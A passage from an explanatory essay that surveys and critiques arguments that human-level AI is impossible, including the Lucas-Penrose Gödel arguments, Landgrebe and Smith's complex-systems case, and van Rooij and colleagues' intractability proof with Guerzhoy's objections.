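The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Guerzhoy takes it as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model limited to the previous ten characters can't add two fifty-digit numbers, because most of the digits it needs are outside that window when it starts the answer. That limit is certain for n-gram models, but it applies to language models only as far as they resemble them,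 and the resemblance arguably weakens with more training.

Bender and Alexander Koller had made a different argument in 2020, that training on text alone, without any connection to the things that words refer to, "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". This is a category-error argument. But they also predicted that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond the language model GPT-2 and probably beyond any model trained only on text. Guerzhoy treats this prediction as a claim about learnability, and the next model, GPT-3, appears to have refuted it. GPT-3's success is not evidence against the argument about meaning.

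For the first two kinds of argument, Guerzhoy also separates claims that a task *is* out of reach from claims that it *may be*. Saying that a task is out of reach requires a proof, but saying that it may be is a conjecture, which gives an engineer no strong reason to stop trying.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments that first seem to be about something else are about learnability. He isn't a neutral judge of that category, because his main example of what careful classification can achieve is his own published criticism of the best-known proof that human-level AI is unlearnable. The classification could be right even if the criticism were wrong, so the proof needs a separate check.

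Readers who know theorems about AI only by name can also misunderstand them. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results, including Gödel's and Turing's theorems, the no-free-lunch theorems and various limits on explaining or controlling AI. According to their table, several of these results have no proof. They also assume that goal-achieving intelligent behaviour is computable, and they take results like Gödel's to rule out complete guarantees of security, not intelligent machines.

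### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas drew the opposite conclusion. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that Gödel's theorem proves that minds aren't machines. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for simple arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "this system can't prove this formula". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false, so a consistent system can't prove it. The formula is therefore true.
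2. A machine applies a definite set of rules to a definite set of starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some such system.
3. For every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is therefore a true formula that the machine can't produce as true.
4. A human mind can see that this formula is true.
5. So no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

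An engineer could add the missing formula to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas answers that this makes a new machine, which has a new formula that it can't prove. Even a machine that kept adding such formulas forever would still have one that it couldn't prove. Alan Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine in this way hasn't beaten all machines at once. Lucas replies that nobody needs to beat them all at once, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine has to specify a single machine that does everything a mind does.

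The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument succeeded, the mind would not be a computer, and nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. But the gap between mind and machine would be tiny. Lucas accepts that machines may one day outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and he calls the question they can't answer "niggling". A machine with only that weakness could still be AGI as OpenAI's charter or Morris and colleagues define it, so the argument wouldn't rule out AGI in those senses even if it were correct.

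The fourth step is weak because Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then its formula is true. The machine can often prove that conditional statement too. To go further, a person has to know that the machine is consistent, and Lucas admits that there is no absolute proof of this: "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are."

It is far from obvious that humans are consistent. People often hold contradictory beliefs, and careful mathematicians have trusted inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed safe to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

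A well-known reply to Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. Someone outside a reasoner can therefore sometimes state a truth about that reasoner which the reasoner can't consistently state, and this doesn't require a different kind of mind.

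### Penrose's two versions

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two versions of it in Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*. Both suppose that some formal system F captures a person's mathematical reasoning, and that the person knows this reasoning to be *sound*, meaning that it leads only to truths.

In the first version, a person who knows that their reasoning is sound would know that F is sound. They could then see the truth of F's Gödel formula, which F can't prove. But the person would have to recognise that F is their own reasoning, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that introspection could reveal this. A brain scan might, but it would supply information from outside F, so no contradiction would follow.

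Penrose argues that anyone shown F could check it by confirming that each axiom is true and each rule valid. Chalmers points out that F could be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

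The second version doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose Ada assumes that she is F, and let F′ be F with the extra statement "Ada is F". Ada knows that she is sound, so on that assumption she can conclude that F′ is sound too and that its Gödel formula is true. F′ can't prove that formula, but Ada, reasoning from the assumption that she is F, should be able to prove exactly what F′ can. From this contradiction, Penrose concludes that no formal system captures Ada's reasoning. Chalmers notes that the argument would show only that Ada can't *know* that she is F.

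Chalmers thinks Penrose blames the wrong assumption for the contradiction. Adapting a result of the logician Martin Löb, he shows that being certain of one's own consistency causes a contradiction without any help from F. Write $B(A)$ for "I believe $A$". Suppose that a reasoner can do basic arithmetic, believes whatever it can assert, knows that it draws ordinary inferences, and knows what it believes. Suppose also that it is certain that it is consistent, so it asserts $\neg B(\text{false})$. A standard construction then gives a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "I don't believe $G$":

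$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G)$$

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. If the reasoner believed $G$, it would believe $\neg B(G)$, because the two are equivalent. It would also believe $B(G)$, because it knows what it believes. So it would believe a contradiction.
2. The reasoner can work this out for itself, so it knows that $B(G) \rightarrow B(\text{false})$.
3. It is certain that it doesn't believe anything contradictory. It therefore concludes $\neg B(G)$, which is equivalent to $G$.
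4. It has now asserted $G$, so it believes $G$, and by step 1 it believes a contradiction.

None of these steps assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so a mind that was not a computer would run into the same contradiction. The natural assumption to give up is therefore that people can be certain of their own consistency, but Penrose's argument needs that assumption.

Neither version of Penrose's argument rules out that people are sound formal systems that can't recognize their own soundness. This doesn't show that human thought is computable. Penrose suggests that quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny structures inside brain cells, might give the brain noncomputable powers. This physical claim could be true, but Chalmers thinks that someone who rejects the Gödel arguments has little reason to believe it.

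### The argument from complex systems

*Why machines will still not rule the world*, by Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, reaches an equally strong conclusion without relying on Gödel. The paper defends their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't claim that intelligence needs anything beyond physics. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

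1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer runs algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

"Complex" is a technical term here. In a complex system, the parts depend on one another, the system never settles into equilibrium, its behaviour varies with context, and the set of states it could be in keeps changing. A mechanical watch, by contrast, is merely complicated, and equations describe it well. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems.

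Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a complex system. They write that they don't regard the dynamics of such a system as uncomputable *once known*, so their conclusion is not a claim that intelligence is uncomputable, although it sounds like one. Of the five kinds of impossibility, theirs is closest to unlearnability, extended to cover models that people write by hand.

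The formal part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one sufficiently long run equals the average over all possible runs. For a quantity $X$ that changes over time,

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

A process is *non-ergodic* if this equation fails. *Why machines will still not rule the world* borrows an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes everything on a coin toss, again and again. Heads multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is

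$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% per round. But a single gambler who gets equal numbers of heads and tails has a typical multiplier of

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949,$$

which is a loss of about 5% per round. After 20 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 have £265 on average, but the median gambler has £35. About a quarter of them are ahead, and a few very lucky ones hold most of the money.

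Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. A model that makes few errors on its training examples is guaranteed to make few errors later only if the later examples come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later distribution always differs from the earlier one and the guarantee never applies.

Their own example shows a problem with this step. The gamble is non-ergodic, but the odds are the same in every round. A program that watched a few thousand rounds could estimate the odds and work out that it should stake only a quarter of its money each time. Its typical multiplier would then be

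$$\sqrt{1.125 \times 0.9} \approx 1.006,$$

so it would slowly get richer. A process can therefore be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn and to act in. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system and say that the example doesn't generalise. But then something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why real systems are impossible to model.

A system can also succeed without a mathematical guarantee that it will. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no such guarantee of driving safely in Lisbon, but most people manage. Landgrebe and Smith agree that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and say this is what they mean by intelligence. Brains don't contain exact models of their surroundings either, so coping with a complex world can't require one.

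### Universal approximation and the simulation of brains

*Why machines will still not rule the world* answers two theoretical objections. The first appeals to the *universal approximation theorems*, which show that a simple neural network with enough units can copy any continuous function as closely as we like, over a bounded range of inputs. The network has the form

$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b),$$

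where $A$, $b$ and $C$ contain its adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each unit, which can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial. For example, let $\sigma$ turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers alone. Then three units are enough to make a triangular bump:

$$\sigma(x) - 2\sigma(x-1) + \sigma(x-2)$$

This expression is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$, and is 0 again from $x = 2$. A network can approximate any continuous curve, such as the temperature over a day, by adding narrow bumps of different heights. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it.

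Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. They are right, which is why arguments about what networks can represent usually become arguments about what they can learn. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded ranges, whereas the world is open and keeps changing, so there may be no stable function to copy. This is less convincing, because a fixed function can take the whole history of events as its input. In chess, for example, a position may be new, but the rules for choosing the right move needn't change. The range of inputs can also be bounded, since a human lifetime contains only a bounded amount of experience.

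The second objection comes from physics. According to the *Church-Turing thesis*, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about physical systems, now called the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*. Under this principle, a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle holds and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate the brain.

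Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation needs the brain's equations and its exact starting state, which involves roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, together with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it wouldn't predict an open environment.

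The first two answers are good. The principle gives a reason to doubt Penrose's claim that no computer could simulate the brain, but it doesn't help an engineer build a simulation. The third answer requires too much, because a simulated person would respond to whatever happened next, as a real person does, and wouldn't need to predict it.

### Whether a machine needs an exact model of the brain

Simulating a brain particle by particle is necessary only if nothing else can produce intelligent behaviour. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at the same university as Smith, thinks the book's argument fails on this point. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) reconstructs the argument in eight steps. The argument depends mainly on the claims that software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system" is the only way to engineer human-level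 intelligence, and that predictive models of complex systems are mathematically impossible.

Rapaport accepts that the brain may be a complex system but objects to both of these steps. He distinguishes *emulation*, which reproduces how something works, from *simulation*, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A pocket calculator simulates a clerk's long division without emulating anything in the clerk's head. AGI researchers mostly want simulation. People also differ widely in ability, and no standard human brain exists to copy, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range.

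Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in claims of mathematical impossibility. The *epistemic* meaning is that no known method can model complex systems, and the *logical* meaning is that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith make the logical claim and compare it with the halting problem, but they offer no proof like Turing's, which derived a contradiction. They argue that success would need mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who thought such a revolution impossible. The two physicists' opinions carry some weight, but they don't prove the claim.

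Rapaport also argues that a partial model may be enough, and may even work better than a complete one. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would learn far more than one who watched the temperature, but would fly worse. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car could match them without a mathematical proof of its safety. Engineers built steam engines without a complete mathematical analysis. Rapaport compares the argument for impossibility to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

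Rapaport wrote in 2023 that language models only seem to understand, and that AGI would probably need to combine them with other methods, such as explicit programs for common sense. But he argues that no one has shown the missing abilities to be uncomputable.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say we lack an adequate model of intelligence at *any* level of exactness, even for a parrot coping with a new situation. They accept that language models partially model a complex system, well enough to produce mostly correct syntax. This concession matters because nobody wrote down equations for how people construct sentences. Training produced a working model that its developers only partly understand. Since mathematics allows partial models, the main question is how good they can become. Their argument doesn't set an upper limit, but it gives a reason to expect trouble in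 unfamiliar situations, a prediction researchers can test.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* makes such a prediction, namely that machines will fail on sequences of text they haven't seen, as shown by tests that developers constantly renew and keep out of the training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because models routinely handle sentences that nobody has written before. A more charitable reading is that machines can't cope with new *kinds* of situation. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores count against that version too, although those games are much more constrained than the open environments that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. Landgrebe and Smith discuss flawed benchmarks at length, but concede that these don't prove AGI is impossible.

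Their position also illustrates that an impossibility claim implies little about the economy. Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. In a passage Rapaport quotes from their book, they call "finding new occupations for those whose labour will be mechanised" the real challenge.

### A theorem about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

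A more recent result uses Gödel's methods to prove something narrower. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. They define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trust* the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
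- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. One example task is checking whether a program always finishes. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for simplicity that A isn't random and always finishes. As in the halting problem, we can write a program P that does the opposite of what A predicts. P runs A on the question of whether P always finishes, then runs forever if A answers "yes" and stops if A gives any other answer or abstains.

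If A answered "yes", P would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes". But then P always stops, so "yes" is the correct answer. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof and learn the answer, which A can't give. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that make random choices or sometimes fail to finish.

The same trick works on people. Suppose Alice never makes a mistake, and somebody asks her, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so she has to stay silent. The correct answer is therefore "no", as everyone who trusts her can see. So the theorem shows a difference between a reasoner and outside observers, not between machines and humans. A second AI that assumed A was accurate could also solve A's problem, although it would have a problem of its own that it couldn't solve. Panigrahy and Sharan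 say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is generally superior.

Time limits don't remove the difficulty. For any number of steps $T$, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that doesn't stop within $T$ steps. People who trust the system can prove this in a few lines, however large $T$ is, but the system has to abstain unless it runs for almost $T$ steps itself.

They also prove a version for systems that output probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that stops with at least 99% probability but on which the system always abstains.

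These results limit a combination of properties, and giving up any one of the three escapes the theorem:

- A system that is sometimes wrong can still have human-level reasoning. People are sometimes wrong too.
- A system can be accurate without anyone assuming so, in which case nobody is entitled to use the short proof.
- A system can be accurate and trusted but fail on some problems that refer to the system itself.

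The third kind of system could still be AGI under most definitions. Competent AGI, for example, allows some failures, and almost no job involves predicting programs that receive the prediction and then do the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system human-level only if it solves every problem that a human can provably solve. That is far stricter than any ordinary comparison between two people, since each can usually solve some problems that the other can't.

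The theorem matters more for certification. Suppose a company wants an AI to check whether other programs ever do anything on a list of harmful actions. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for this task, provided that the checker always finishes and doesn't itself do anything on the list. If the company is right to assume that its checker never makes a mistake, people can classify some programs that the checker can't. The checker might still classify nearly all the software that people write.

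## Checking the proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The best-known proof that human-level AI is out of reach comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so they accept that a program with human-level abilities could exist in principle, but they claim to prove that finding one by learning from data is intractable. They conclude that AI companies are wrong to call AGI inevitable, that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys".

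The theorem itself seems sound, given assumptions that most complexity theorists accept. The weak point is the step from the theorem to human beings.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The argument starts with a thought experiment. Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer, wants to build an AI that behaves like a person. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Van Rooij and colleagues make her job easier than any real engineer's in several ways:

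- Her data contain no errors, sampling bias or irrelevant details.
- She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does what she wants definitely exists, and it may be fast to run. Her only difficulty is finding it.
- Her method only needs a slight chance of success, and the resulting program only has to be slightly more human-like than random behaviour.

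If even Dr. Ingenia can't succeed, they argue, then real engineers with messy data from the internet can't either.

They call her problem *AI-by-Learning*. She receives a size limit $K$ and a way of drawing examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She has to find a program of at most $K$ bits for an algorithm $A$ that beats random behaviour by a set margin. Her method must succeed with probability at least $\delta(n)$, and success means that, for a random situation $s$ from $\mathcal{D}_n$,

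$$P\big(A(s) \in B_s\big) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

- $s$ is a situation, written as a string of $n$ bits. More detailed situations need a larger $n$.
- $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the distribution for situations of that length.
- $A(s)$ is what the algorithm does in situation $s$.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones that a person might show in situation $s$.
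- $|B_s|/|B|$ is therefore the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat that probability.
- $\delta(n)$ is the probability that Dr. Ingenia's method finds such an algorithm at all.

Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ have to be *non-negligible*, which means that for some fixed $d$ they are at least $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large enough. This is a very weak requirement. Suppose that each situation takes $n = 1{,}000$ bits to describe, the only behaviours are "yes" and "no", people always give one particular answer, and $d = 2$. Then $1/n^2$ is one in a million, so Dr. Ingenia's algorithm has to be right only 50.0001% of the time, and her method has to succeed in only one in a million attempts.

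Setting the bar this low makes the theorem stronger, because anyone who can't clear a low bar can't clear a high one either.

### The reduction

To show that AI-by-Learning is hard, van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. It supplies a size limit $k$ and a way of drawing pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. It also comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

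- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$.
- **Chance:** no program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, predicts $y$ correctly with a probability above $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2^{-n^c}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1/2$, the margin in the chance case is about $10^{-30}$, so the two cases are far apart. The task is difficult because the examples may look equally random in both cases until somebody finds the program. Van Rooij and colleagues base their claim that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable on a 2022 theorem by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.

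They then suppose that some method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the behaviour in that situation, and set $K = k$. A random guess is now right half the time.
2. Run $M$ many times and keep the program it produces each time.
3. Test every program on fresh examples and count its correct predictions.
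4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

For example, suppose $M$ succeeds in 1% of runs, and a successful run gives a program that is right at least 52% of the time. In the perfect case, 500 runs have about a 99% probability of producing at least one such program. Testing each program on 60,000 examples is enough to tell 52% from 50% reliably. In the chance case, no program that $M$ could find does noticeably better than 50%, and the probability that any of the 500 scores above 51% by luck is less than 1%.

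The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with $n$, because $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are non-negligible. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance and, through Hirahara's theorem, for every problem in NP. The reduction goes in the right direction, from a problem already known to be hard to the new one.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the task "provably infeasible", but the proof depends on an unproven assumption. The procedure above uses random examples and occasionally gives a wrong answer, so assuming P ≠ NP isn't enough to produce a contradiction. The proof needs the stronger assumption that NP ⊄ BPP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, even one allowed to make random choices and rare mistakes. Most specialists believe both assumptions.

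The proof depends on the size limit. In the chance case, a program longer than $k$ bits might predict $y$ perfectly. A learner that could return longer programs might then beat chance in both cases, and step 4 would no longer distinguish them. Real developers don't need the shortest program that works, so this is a gap between the theorem and practice. A stronger assumption, that secure encryption is possible, would close the gap. There would then be fast programs that no fast learner could imitate, even with a longer program. Online banking already relies on much the same assumption.

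Van Rooij and colleagues also say that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples as well as an astronomical amount of time, but their theorem concerns only time. If a perfect program of at most a million bits exists, about 70 million examples are almost certain to rule out every program within that limit that is wrong more than 1% of the time. But there are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs to check.

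### Whether the theorem is about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts most of this mathematics but argues that the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ changes during the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 1 of the reduction, it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learned human behaviour very well might be useless on that distribution, and then the reduction would fail at step 2.

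The appendix to the proof avoids this by requiring a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The theorem is then correct, but it is about learning in general. Guerzhoy points out that researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions that can be computed quickly can't be learned from examples.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly put the words in a recognisable order. The theorem requires only that $\mathcal{D}$ be *polytime-sampleable*, meaning that a fast program can generate the examples. This allows distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. For example, a program could choose a secret key and use it to scramble every message it receives. It would generate examples quickly, but predicting them without the key might be infeasible.

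Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. The proof uses no facts about people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and conclude that learning to classify them is intractable. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. Because ImageNet has a fixed size and the theorem is about what happens as $n$ grows, Guerzhoy adds a simpler example: learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for images of any size, but the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

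Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealisations give a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. That would be true if every idealisation made Dr. Ingenia's job easier, but requiring her method to work on every distribution makes it much harder. If a locksmith with perfect tools couldn't make a single key that opens every lock in the world, we couldn't infer from this how hard it is to open one particular front door.

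There is a further problem with calling it intractable to learn any *single* distribution. Dr. Ingenia can use any conceivable method, including one that ignores the data and prints a fixed program. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program that behaves like people exists. A method that prints this program is fast and, as long as the program fits within the size limit, solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, known or unknown. A hardness theorem therefore needs a whole family of distributions, varied enough that no method can have all the answers built in. To prove the result for people, one would have to specify which family human behaviour belongs to and explain why an engineer needs a method for the whole family.

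The low bar in AI-by-Learning also makes it hard to believe van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing AIs fail to meet it. Suppose that $B$ contains every string of 100 letters and spaces. Almost none of these strings is a reply that a person would give to a message, so a chatbot that gave a human-like reply to one message in a hundred would beat chance by a wide margin. Current chatbots do far better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows success on some distributions, but it is good evidence that ordinary conversation isn't one of the hard distributions.

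They also say that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves. This could be true without mattering much. About $10^{301}$ situations can be described with 1,000 bits, so a system that was right in 99.9% of them would still be wrong in about $10^{298}$.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he thinks someone could try to repair the proof. They would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Without one, nobody can prove that a known hard problem reduces to learning human behaviour, because one side of the reduction would be undefined.

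A repair could instead focus on a hard part of human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps a record of everything people do would include the outputs of functions that no fast learner could work out. A clerk with a codebook, for instance, produces encrypted messages. Guerzhoy gives several reasons to doubt that this would work:

- People have limited working memory, so they usually carry out long calculations on paper. If the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier.
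- If the data leave out something essential, such as the clerk's secret key, then learning is impossible for an uninteresting reason.
- People may only carry out algorithms that somebody has already written down. A learner whose data included the code for those algorithms could probably learn them.

I would add that another person couldn't predict the clerk's messages without the codebook either, so an AI that can't predict them could still be at human level. AI-by-Learning also requires only an advantage averaged over all situations, so a small proportion of hopeless cases wouldn't prevent success.

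A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional, meaning they check every part of a picture for the same small patterns. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out this kind of advantage, because it concerns an average over all possible problems. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find the right inductive biases for AGI, but nobody has proved that we can't.

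In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) suggests another reason why the complexity of the process that generates the data needn't prevent a model from learning. The model can learn a simpler distribution that uses probabilities for what it can't predict. For example, a weather forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain at noon next Tuesday can still learn that the probability is about 30%. Similarly, an AI could behave like a person without reproducing the exact calculation in anybody's brain.

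### Hidden parity rules

A learning problem can be easy even if it has a huge number of possible answers. For example, a box has 40 switches and one lamp, and some of the switches are connected to the lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of the *connected* switches are on. This is called a *parity rule*, and the task is to find out which switches are connected. There are $2^{40}$ possible answers, or about 1.1 trillion.

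Each observation of the lamp gives us an equation. Take a box with only three switches, and let $a_i$ be 1 if switch $i$ is connected and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that the lamp is on when switches 1 and 2 are on, on when switches 2 and 3 are on, and off when all three are on. In arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$, this means

$$a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad a_2 + a_3 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0.$$

Putting the first equation into the third gives $a_3 = 1$, so $a_2 = 0$ and $a_1 = 1$. Switches 1 and 3 are connected. With 40 switches, 40 independent equations determine the answer in the same way, and a computer can solve them almost instantly. Random observations sometimes repeat information we already have, but 50 are enough in more than 99.9% of cases.

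Now suppose the lamp is faulty and shows the wrong result 10% of the time. The chance that 40 observations are all correct is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, and a single error usually makes the answer wrong. Solving the equations also involves adding them together, so errors accumulate. The sum of 20 equations is correct only 50.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

With 40 switches, a computer can find the answer by solving one batch of 40 observations after another and checking each solution against a few hundred other observations. It will fairly soon reach a batch with no errors. But with 1,000 switches, the chance that a batch has no errors is about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time, and the security of some encryption schemes depends on none existing.

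The learning method matters as well as the noise. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the network's errors. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that gradient-based learning can't solve this puzzle in polynomial time even without noise. A guess that is wrong about one switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about twenty. Small changes to the network therefore give almost no indication of how to reduce its errors.

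This suggests a more promising argument for sceptics than the one van Rooij and colleagues make. Their theorem covers every possible learning method, so it can't identify a weakness specific to neural networks. Proof that an essential human ability depends on rules like parity would be a serious problem for current training methods, even if some other method could learn the rules easily. But for many human abilities, unlike parity, partial knowledge seems to be useful. A child who knows half the words in a sentence can often guess what it means.

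### The authors' answers

Van Rooij and colleagues don't accept that impressive AI systems are evidence against their view. They argue that systems that look human-like in casual tests turn out not to be in more rigorous ones, and they cite studies in which this happened. They say that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Rigorous tests do find failures that casual ones miss. But if every success shows only that the test was too easy, it is hard to see what result could count against their view. Their theorem also isn't needed to explain the failures, since any imperfect system would have some.

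They extend their conclusion to individual abilities, including language, reasoning and perception, because they consider each of these already open-ended. They also argue that building a mind from separately learned parts can't be tractable, because then learning the whole mind would be tractable too. This argument works only if learning the whole mind is intractable, so it has the same gap as the original proof.

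Guerzhoy reports that both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij emphasize that the distributions can be sampled in polynomial time and are not completely arbitrary. This restriction answers an objection that the proof relies on distributions that nothing could physically generate. It doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, because it still allows distributions that have nothing to do with people.

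The paper, which first circulated as a preprint in 2023, also argues that anyone who says AGI is inevitable has to prove that a tractable procedure for finding it exists and that they have one. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who says success is guaranteed, but too much to ask of someone who says it is likely, because people often make justified predictions about engineering without a proof that the method will work.

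The fact that nobody has met the challenge is also no evidence about whether human-level AI is possible, if the challenge is to produce a tractable algorithm for AI-by-Learning as the paper defines it. Such an algorithm would have to work on every distribution, so if the usual assumptions are right, nobody will ever produce one, even if human behaviour is easy to learn. An engineer who built a perfectly human-like AI still wouldn't have met the challenge.

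Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification is useful, but the more important missing assumption is about the data. The Dutch trade publication Computable reports the much stronger claim that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI through machine learning, and quotes van Rooij calling it "impossible". The theorem doesn't support this claim, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with $n$ and gives no figure for any particular task.

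In an article from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, the researchers also compare AI models to tide tables. People could predict the tides long before they understood what caused them, and nobody would say that the tables explain the tides. This is a good argument against treating a language model as a theory of the mind. But it is in tension with the claim that human behaviour can't be learned from data, because the people who used tide tables predicted the tides successfully without a theory.

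Guerzhoy's critique came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. In his 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments, he returns to the dispute and mentions no formal reply from van Rooij and colleagues.

### The argument from evolution

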